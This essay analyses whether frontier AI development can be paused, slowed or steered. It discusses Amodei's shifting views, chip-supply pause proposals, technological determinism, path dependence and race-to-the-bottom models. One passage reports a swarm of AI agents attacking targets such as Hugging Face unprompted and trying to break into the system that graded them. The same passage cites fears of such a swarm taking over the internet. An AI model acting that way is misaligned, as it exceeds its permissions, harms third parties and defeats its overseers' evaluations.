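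The leading companies could do more together. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If he is right, a joint halt would keep the frontier from advancing until the next company reached it, so the two would gain roughly as much time as their current lead. Scientists have managed this kind of restraint. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference with keeping early research on DNA technologies from outpacing understanding of the risks. It adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones may, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei also writes that some useful forms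 of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

States have far more power than developers to stop a technology. Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or have strong reasons to want it. Frontier AI needs enormous infrastructure, which would make a ban easier to enforce, but a great many people want it.

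Frontier AI may also have something close to a single point of enforcement. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026), by three Berkeley professors, points to the supply of specialised chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German firm for the mirrors.

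The professors propose that governments halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved models. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone who cheated would need to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and persuade everyone that the chips were doing something else. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

They belong to the group whose report they are describing, so they are not neutral, but they admit serious difficulties. Governments would need a sufficiently complete count of existing chips. More efficient training methods would make cheating easier to hide, and leaders in Washington and Beijing might lack the patience to keep cooperating. Amodei is more pessimistic about verification, which is why he thinks a full global pause is unlikely, according to The Indian Express. This disagreement is largely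 about chips and inspections, so technical work could narrow it.

A separate obstacle is that the American and Chinese governments do not currently want to halt frontier training, though together they might well be able to. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development.

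### Infeasible or undesirable

In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that leaves those states out, but the other two would count even against a pause that everyone obeyed.

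thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. This is a fair request, because the two answers lead to different policies. Someone who thinks a global pause desirable but infeasible should want governments to learn how to count chips and inspect data centres. Someone who thinks it undesirable has much less reason to want that, and may even hope that nobody finds a way.

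In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) doubts that anyone could establish a global pause that achieved its aims. Belrose separately argues that such a pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. On this view, the measures that make a pause more feasible may also make it less desirable. A supporter of the chip proposal would reply that inspecting a few very large facilities requires much less power than policing everyone who owns a computer. How long that remains true depends on how quickly training becomes cheaper.

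Whether a pause is desirable also depends on its length. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that one more year of delay might reduce the total risk to humanity even if other dangerous technologies went ahead, but that a delay of centuries probably would not. Each year of safety research would eventually add less than the last, while somebody could still create something else as dangerous, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. A person can therefore consistently support a pause of a few years and oppose stopping for good, so the claim that a pause is undesirable needs a separate defence from the claim that a permanent stop is.

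### Whether steering requires the power to stop

A developer that sets a safety condition promises not to train or release a model that fails it. If the developer can never refuse to go ahead, the promise is empty. Its staff can still run the tests and publish the results, but a bad result will not stop the release.

Amodei appears to accept this. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be safe. thezvi doubts the promise because Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would reach that conclusion or why it would then act. The promise would be easier to believe if Anthropic said in advance which findings would make it stop.

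However, the argument proves less than it seems to, because a developer can publish a safety technique, redesign a model or pay for a defence without threatening to stop. To enforce a safety condition, it only needs to be able to hold back a particular model, which is much easier than halting the field.

Which repairs a developer can insist on depends on how long it can delay a release. Suppose it can hold back a model for three months before the loss of customers becomes intolerable. It can then insist on any repair that takes three months or less, but if a fault takes eight months to repair, it will be under great pressure to release the model anyway. Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that the United States might "spend" part of its lead on safety follows the same reasoning on a national scale.

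Withholding a model is also not enough to steer the technology. If a rival releases an equivalent model with the same fault, the public faces much the same danger even though the first developer kept its word. A developer needs the power to refuse release in order to enforce safety conditions, but using that power steers the technology only if rivals don't release a similar model, or if somebody uses the delay to prepare.

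### From steering to slowing

Amodei's April 2025 essay did not include speed in its list of what people could change about AI. But its remark about using up a lead shows that he already thought some delay was possible under the right conditions. He expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time unless export controls kept advanced chips from China. If they did reach it at the same time, he thought any slowdown would be "essentially impossible".

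Amodei was still sceptical of restraint in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against "doomerism", which he described as thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. He also complained of people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" (quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted a bleaker passage, in which he wrote that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain such a prize at all.

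By July his emphasis had changed. He and several co-founders of Anthropic signed an open letter from employees of frontier developers that called for the ability to pace AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the letter and cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones.

In September he called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. In November he wrote that developers had to slow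 down as well as steer, and proposed laws to that end.

This reversal is smaller than it looks. Amodei has consistently said that people cannot stop AI, but people may be able to slow a technology they cannot stop. According to The Indian Express, he still thinks American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese ones are free to advance, and he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. His view of how badly developers need extra time has changed the most.

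Still, Amodei's new position somewhat weakens his old one. In 2025 he attributed progress to forces too powerful to stop. If companies and governments can hold those forces back for a year or two, as he now hopes, he doesn't explain why they could not do so for five. Critics have also questioned his motives, and Alberto mentions the theory that the September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let developers keep their commercial advantage, which would suit a company in the lead. This possible self-interest is a reason to examine the details of his plan, but it does not reduce the danger.

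### The pause that did not happen

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, while Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not.

Amodei maintains that a pause "made little sense" when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. He compares using those models to study the dangers of later systems to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By contrast, he describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

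The knowledge problem applies here too. Developers could learn little from AI while it was easier to restrain, and they had to make it more powerful to have something worth studying. Koh and Sanguanmoo broadly agree. They think the 2023 letter "seems premature" with hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei says the attack did little economic damage, so it does not refute them, but it does weaken their argument from the absence of harm.

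The reply to Amodei is that the power problem has grown since 2023, when a pause would have faced fewer obstacles. In January 2026, Amodei himself described the money at stake as a trap. By September, the two leading developers were competing for dominance ahead of very large share listings, and the American president had refused to slow down for fear of losing to China.

Governments could also have used the six months to start counting chips, working out how to inspect data centres or deciding who could order a halt, none of which requires a capable model. They would not have finished any of this in six months, but a start in 2023 would have made the slowdown that Amodei now wants easier to arrange. However, they could have begun without a pause in training, so this reply is stronger as a criticism of three years of waiting than as a defence of the letter.

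Control has become harder since 2023 and opposition to it has grown, but waiting has probably also made more people willing to accept the burdens of control. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast, and Alberto argues that the recent hacks prepared people to take Amodei's warning seriously. Few people could have pointed to comparable incidents in 2023.

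## Whether a technology's direction is already fixed

When Amodei wrote that people can steer the bus, he assumed that the technology could develop in more than one direction. Technological determinism is the view that technologies develop along a course that human choices barely alter. If that is true, a developer that holds back one design and funds another may affect who builds the technology and when, but the technology itself will turn out much the same.

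In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from reaching the valley floor.

The three men founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. According to its launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, it develops virtual work environments where AI agents can practise office jobs. Besiroglu had earlier co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Fortune reported that the director of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor for leaving Epoch AI to start Mechanize. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, which gains if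 they believe that automation is coming anyway.

The fullest reply came three weeks later, in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to keep people economically useful. His title compares Mechanize's view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before each person's birth whether to save or damn them. Drago thinks Mechanize's view appeals to people because it relieves them of blame.

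### From the tech tree to full automation

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the tech tree and argue that people discover it rather than design it. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the term to two strategy games, the 1980 board game *Civilization* and Sid Meier's 1991 video game. Players of the video game share one tree but choose which branch to climb first. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether real societies have that choice.

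Barnett and colleagues claim that an invention follows soon after its preconditions are in place, and they cite cases in which several people independently invented the same thing. They add that isolated societies develop similar tools and institutions, which suggests to them that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

None of this rules out refusing a technology, so Barnett and colleagues turn to incentives to argue that refusal is unlikely when the technology is valuable enough. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five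 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people will not forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, although they may manage to delay it or regulate its use.

They think AI that replaces workers has an advantage of this kind. A person using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They apply the same reasoning to virtually every job. They expect tools that assist workers to sell for as long as AI remains limited, and then to lose to AI that needs no worker.

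The essay also argues that people should hasten full automation because it would bring medical cures, longer lives and enormous wealth. Someone who accepts that automation is inevitable could still disagree with this and want it to come later.

### Same invention, different design

There is good evidence that people can independently invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through the solution. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost identical telephones. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that scientific discoveries were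 normally made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

Such cases show that inventors are often replaceable. If Bell had chosen another career, people would probably still have had telephones within a year or two. Most AI researchers, and some AI companies, may well be replaceable in the same way.

But people can invent the same thing at the same time and still build it differently. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. By 1944 both countries had jet fighters in service. The British Meteor's engines compressed air by flinging it outwards from a spinning wheel, while the German Me 262's engines drove it straight back through rows of blades.

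Leaded petrol is a more troubling example. Somebody would surely have cured engine knock in the 1920s, but not necessarily with lead, because alcohol could have done it too.

The timing of a technology is also less fixed than the essay suggests. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is very short on the scale of history, but in 2025 Amodei hoped that a lead over China of up to two years might give American developers time for safety work.

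The preconditions depend partly on choice, since computing power becomes available only when people pay for it. Drago calls the AI industry a trillion-dollar example of people changing the order of invention. Google published the design on which today's language models are based, although secrecy would have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. This history does not look much like technology simply following the easiest course, but nobody can verify Drago's figure, and a determinist would say that some other company would soon have done the same.

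A list of things that several people invented also leaves out what nobody invented and what people invented and then lost. Drago mentions the mechanical computer that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC to track the heavens. As far as he knows, nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

### What isolated societies had in common

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Drago replies that the Aztecs did not use the wheel for transport, although Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to run on them. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals.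 Drago answers that people could have pushed the carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs.

A determinist can say that wheeled transport did reach Mexico in the end. Drago considers this unfalsifiable, because determinists can always say that a neglected technology did not matter enough or has not had enough time. He is partly right. Barnett and colleagues offer a test that people could apply in advance, based on how large an advantage a technology gives and how quickly, but they apply it in determinism's favor. They count encryption as uncontrollable after five years of failed restrictions, yet they infer "relatively little" from a whole generation without human cloning, because its benefits would take many decades to appear.

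They also draw a parallel with evolution, in which vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately acquired eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. The two eyes are wired differently. A vertebrate's nerve fibres run in front of its retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while an octopus's run behind the retina and leave none. A camera-like eye may have been the only good solution, but the blind spot was avoidable, and vertebrates have been stuck with it ever since.

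In *Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, senyakk answers a colleague who had argued that influence follows a power law, with a very small number of people and moments deciding most of what happens. Small differences at those moments then send history in different directions. The colleague also argued that a technology's effects depend on the society around it. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed society far less there, partly because Chinese has thousands of characters.

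senyakk regards this as a delay on the way to the same destination, since movable type did eventually prevail and computers now handle Chinese script with ease. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat, because the industry needed to support it did not exist. senyakk therefore agrees with Mechanize that automation is inevitable. What people can decide, in senyakk's view, is where they introduce it, how fast, and for whose benefit, and most people have little say in this because so few own the technology.

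The argument about power laws explains events better than it explains inventions. Drago mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Petrov may have had an enormous effect on what nuclear weapons did to the world, though he had none on whether they existed. Developers who want to steer AI are also trying to change what a technology does to the world.

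Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of determinism and reaches a similar conclusion from the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern such distant places forever, so the American colonies, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. The Americans won independence quickly, while Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully. When India became independent, millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Keller adds that some water has still not reached the bottom of the sea because it has been frozen in glaciers for over a million years.

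Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity is not very good at acting as a single agent today but may be getting better, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose its path through the tech tree. This is a real gap in the essay, which treats present levels of coordination as permanent. But the objection does little to help anyone who needs that coordination within the next few years.

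senyakk and Keller concede that some form of advanced automation will arrive, and the concession costs the steering view very little. Amodei never claimed that developers could prevent AI, only that they could steer it, and most of the evidence for convergence is too coarse to show otherwise.

### Whether replacement beats assistance

The premise about full automation has the least evidence, because Barnett and colleagues support it mainly with the example of cleaning rooms. Drago thinks AI designed to assist people could compete for a long time, because individuals who want help with their work outnumber companies that want to replace their staff. Firms selling assistance can therefore test their products on more customers and improve faster. He also expects an assistant that has learned from a person's local knowledge to do some tasks better than a general model.

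Drago's main precedent is renewable energy. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal at first, but governments subsidised them, and manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, until the price was competitive. Drago exaggerates when he says renewables produce close to half of the world's electricity; that figure is closer to their share of generating capacity. The example still exposes a weakness in the claim that people can restrain a technology only when it has a good substitute. Barnett and colleagues treat the substitute as something that either exists or does not, but in this case people created one over decades, with a great deal of public money.

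However, solar panels and coal produce the same electricity, while an assisted worker and a machine that needs no worker will differ in cost as long as the worker has to be paid. If AI improves until the worker adds nothing, customers who care only about price and quality will leave the worker out. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee his approach will work, and that his market would become less attractive if its customers lost their incomes. This is why he wants to start now. His argument is plausible for some years but much weaker as a long-run prediction.

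A few years could matter a good deal. Drago quotes an estimate Barnett published earlier in 2025, which gave a one in three chance that AI would push human wages below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett and his co-founders expect taxes, investments and charity to support people instead. If so, it matters greatly whether governments have those arrangements ready before wages fall that far.

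Drago also finds it odd that people who think automation is inevitable work so hard to bring it about, and compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to incite one. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can hasten automation or wait for others to do it. But if a company can change when automation arrives without changing when the safeguards do, it can change which comes first. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity will develop its technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses.

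Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and studies how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. People who see a technology this way have little reason to ask for a vote on it, and an engineer who does can take a job at Mechanize without feeling guilty.

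### Competition as the driving force

Barnett and colleagues say physics and incentives fix the course of technology, but do not explain in much detail how incentives override millions of separate decisions. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. Scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss one another's work, and Dafoe thought they were rejecting a valuable idea. He called his theory military-economic adaptationism.

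Competition between societies works rather like natural selection. Societies combine tools, laws and labour in different ways, and some combinations produce more wealth or stronger armies than others. A society that falls behind has to copy the leaders or risk losing its markets and perhaps its independence. Eventually the surviving societies resemble one another, and technology seems to have followed its own course, although people made every decision.

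The mechanism works only if competition is strong enough to disadvantage those who abstain, the technology makes a real difference to who wins, and the losers have time to fall behind. Dafoe put particular weight on the scale of observation. Over centuries and continents, technology can appear to determine how people live, while a historian who follows one laboratory for five years will mostly find people arguing and making choices, and both descriptions can be accurate.

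Japan's rulers restricted firearms and foreign trade for more than two centuries, while no stronger power was in a position to punish them for it. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853. By the mid-1870s Japan had a railway, a conscript army and a new government determined to catch up with the West.

The pressure also rises and falls for the world as a whole. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that governments speed up the adoption of technology when they fear attack or coercion by other states. In two centuries of data, they found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, which made competition fiercer. This fits Dafoe's theory, and it also means that a force determinists present as constant depends on international politics, which people can sometimes change.

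AI meets most of Dafoe's conditions. The United States and China are rivals, the leading companies compete for the same customers, and nearly everyone involved expects the technology to matter enormously. The condition about time is less clear. In *Engines of power*, written after Dafoe had joined DeepMind, Ding and Dafoe (2023) study how technologies with many uses, such as electricity, affect military power. They found that electricity's effects were broad but slow to arrive, and that many came indirectly, through a more productive economy. If AI follows this pattern, a country that spends an extra year on safety will not lose a war because of it. But AI's effects could arrive faster than electricity's, particularly if models help build their successors.

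Competition also discourages a safeguard only to the extent that it loses a developer customers, money or time. So even if Dafoe is right, developers keep some freedom over every feature of AI that does not affect who wins. How much freedom they keep over features that put them at a disadvantage is a question for models of races.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

A better design can also lose because another one started earlier. Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events, including small or accidental ones. Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how this happens to technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them because makers learn from experience, parts get cheaper, and more engineers know how to run them.

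A simplified version of Arthur's model has two reactor designs, A and B. Half of all electricity companies value A 10 points more than B, and the other half value B 10 points more than A. Each reactor sold makes its design worth 2 points more to all later buyers. Companies order one reactor each, in random order, and at first they all buy the design they prefer. But once A is six sales ahead, it has gained 12 points on B, which outweighs the 10-point preference for B, so every company buys A from then on.

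Design A's lead rises or falls by one with each order, as if by coin toss, so one design will eventually lead by six. On average this takes 36 orders. Each design starts with an even chance of taking the whole market, but if a navy buys three A reactors before the market opens, A's chance rises to 75 percent. These odds don't depend on which design would have been better after equal development.

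Something similar seems to have happened with nuclear power. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, writes that people consider light water inferior to other technologies, but that it dominates the market largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily. The Navy wanted compact reactors for submarines, but compactness is not what an electricity company needs most. When companies began to order reactors, light water was already ahead of its rivals, and they never caught up.

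The dominance of light-water reactors did not look inevitable at first. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. According to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, the French sold the last such plant to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. By the end of 1975, only Canada's heavy-water reactor survived as a possible competitor to light-water reactors.

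This account is weakest where it calls light water reactors inferior. Nobody built hundreds of gas-cooled reactors and spent decades improving them, so nobody knows how good they would have become. Two governments made a determined effort with gas-cooled reactors and failed, which might mean that light water was the better choice. The evidence better supports the claim that the Navy influenced the outcome than the claim that it led the world to the wrong reactor. Di Nucci (2019) also traces the growth of the nuclear industry to know-how that passed from military to civilian organisations.

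*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer type, even after severe accidents. This is another example of entrenchment, and it began with a purchase that had little to do with power stations.

One early customer, the Navy, had more influence over which kind of reactor the world would use than a strict determinist can allow. But the Navy was not trying to steer the electricity industry. A developer that wants to steer AI would need to know which of its early choices will last, and people usually discover this afterwards. AI also has increasing returns, since programmers write most of their software for the chips and models that already have the most users.

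### When people held back

Barnett and colleagues say that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. The obvious test is to look at technologies that people have held back.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments.

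Nobody had the legal power to enforce the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but the US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the American research, and in 1976 it made safety guidelines a condition of its grants. Scientists also cared about their reputations, and the field was small enough for them to know what others were doing. The commercial incentive was still weak, since Genentech, the first important company to use recombinant DNA, was founded only in 1976. Military incentives existed, and the moratorium did not restrain them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then built up a secret programme that used genetic engineering on dangerous germs.

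The moratorium counts as steering because the scientists used the delay to write rules that would not otherwise have existed so early. It also resembles what Amodei wants for AI, because the people who understood the technology warned about it themselves before it had done any harm. But the halt covered a few types of experiment for a few months, when hardly anyone stood to lose money. Frontier AI developers would have to hold back their main product, and no single funder can set conditions for all of them.

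Restraint has lasted longer with heritable genome editing, in which scientists alter an embryo's DNA so that the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, the tool that made this practical, dates from 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment remains the only confirmed case. No worldwide treaty forbids the practice, but many countries do, and since 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications to try it.

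A limit on embryo editing ought to be much harder to enforce than a limit on frontier AI, since a fertility clinic is far easier to hide than a data centre. The restraint has held mainly because few people have had a strong reason to break it. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having their embryos screened, and a government hoping to breed better soldiers would have to wait twenty years for them to grow up. Barnett and colleagues explain the absence of human cloning in much the same way, and here they are convincing. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, so the restraint may soon be harder to maintain.

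Nuclear weapons are the best example of restraint against a strong incentive, although Barnett and colleagues cite them as evidence for the opposite view. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. Governments did not halt the technology, and the countries that already had weapons built many more, but inspections, pressure and promises of protection have kept the bomb from spreading to most of the states that could have acquired it. It helped that plants for making bomb material are large and hard to hide.

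Those plants share some features with the data centres and chip factories that AI requires, so the precedent attracts advocates of a pause. But the nuclear case supports slowing a technology's spread more than it supports stopping its leaders, and in AI the leaders' models cause the most concern. The incentives also differ. Sweden and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes under political pressure, but neither had to take away a product that its companies were selling and its citizens used every day.

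## How competition limits what one developer can change

Safety work usually affects which company is ahead, because it takes time, money and computing power that a company could otherwise use to release a better model sooner.

### The race to the bottom

Suppose two companies each expect to release a model in twelve months and plan to spend the last three months testing it. One drops a month of tests, which puts it a month ahead. The other can accept second place or drop a month too and draw level. Either can then cut another month. If they continue until neither tests at all, both release after nine months, neither is ahead, and both models are more dangerous than the ones they meant to build.

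In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them kept up their safety work, but each expects to gain by cutting its own. A careful developer that refuses to follow loses its position, and eventually leaves the frontier if it cannot bear the losses. Collingridge worried that rivals would all perfect the same product, whereas in a race to the bottom they make the product worse.

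Developers face competitive pressure from both customers and investors. Customers can see how capable a model is but cannot easily judge how safe it is. Switching is hard once they have built their work around one supplier, so a company that arrives late may find that they have already committed to a rival. Investors fund chips and data centres long before these earn anything back, and they have less reason to fund a company that has slipped to third place. This matters more than usual while Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to list their shares.

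Skilled researchers are scarce, and Askell and colleagues count them among the resources a leader can secure before its rivals do. But researchers can also press a developer to put safety ahead of speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that several safety researchers left leading AI laboratories in 2024, complaining that release dates were taking precedence over safety.

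Competition between states adds to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation between them harder. Officials might even tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. This is a forecast about how officials would reason, but Trump's remark about winning AI suggests it is not far-fetched.

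All this assumes that being first is worth a lot, which Askell and colleagues admit may be wrong. A company that arrives second can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the law to settle, and some scholars think these advantages often outweigh the leader's. Companies developing AI may also have to keep competing to stay ahead, without any of them ever winning for good. Drug companies also gain a lot by reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

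### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to the bottom mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly determines who wins when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small, a team can gain far more by reducing safety than by being more capable.

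A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

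Teams that know only their own capability, *x*, choose a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *e* is enmity, again up to a limit of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can win by setting its own safety at *s* − Δ, which would earn it *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win earns it *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose that safety level without being undercut.

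When *µ* is 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Most of the paper's claims hold when checked against its own formulas. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every case, and so does making skill more important. Adding teams never lowers the risk when teams know nothing or everything.

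The abstract overstates the effect of information when it says that danger increases the more teams know. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when enmity is below 1 and skill counts for little, the world is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own, as the lower half of the table shows. Armstrong and colleagues concede this later in the paper.

The effect of adding teams is also less simple when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *µ* exceeds about 3.8. The paper says that more teams "certainly" make things worse when skill counts for little, but by its own formula, going from two teams to three in that case slightly lowers the risk if enmity is below one seventh.

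The case where everyone knows everything is the most instructive for a single careful developer. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without losing the race, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it insists on 0.5, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to just over 80 percent. A developer that tries to be safer than its lead allows therefore makes disaster more likely. If enmity fell to 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

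These percentages are not forecasts, because the scales are arbitrary. The model is also simplified. Teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, and the race ends when somebody wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts every firm equally. All teams have the same enmity and fear disaster equally, so none is more conscientious than the others. The model therefore cannot settle whether a careful developer should stay in a race against a reckless one.

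However, Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little, which amounts to raising *µ*. They also recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

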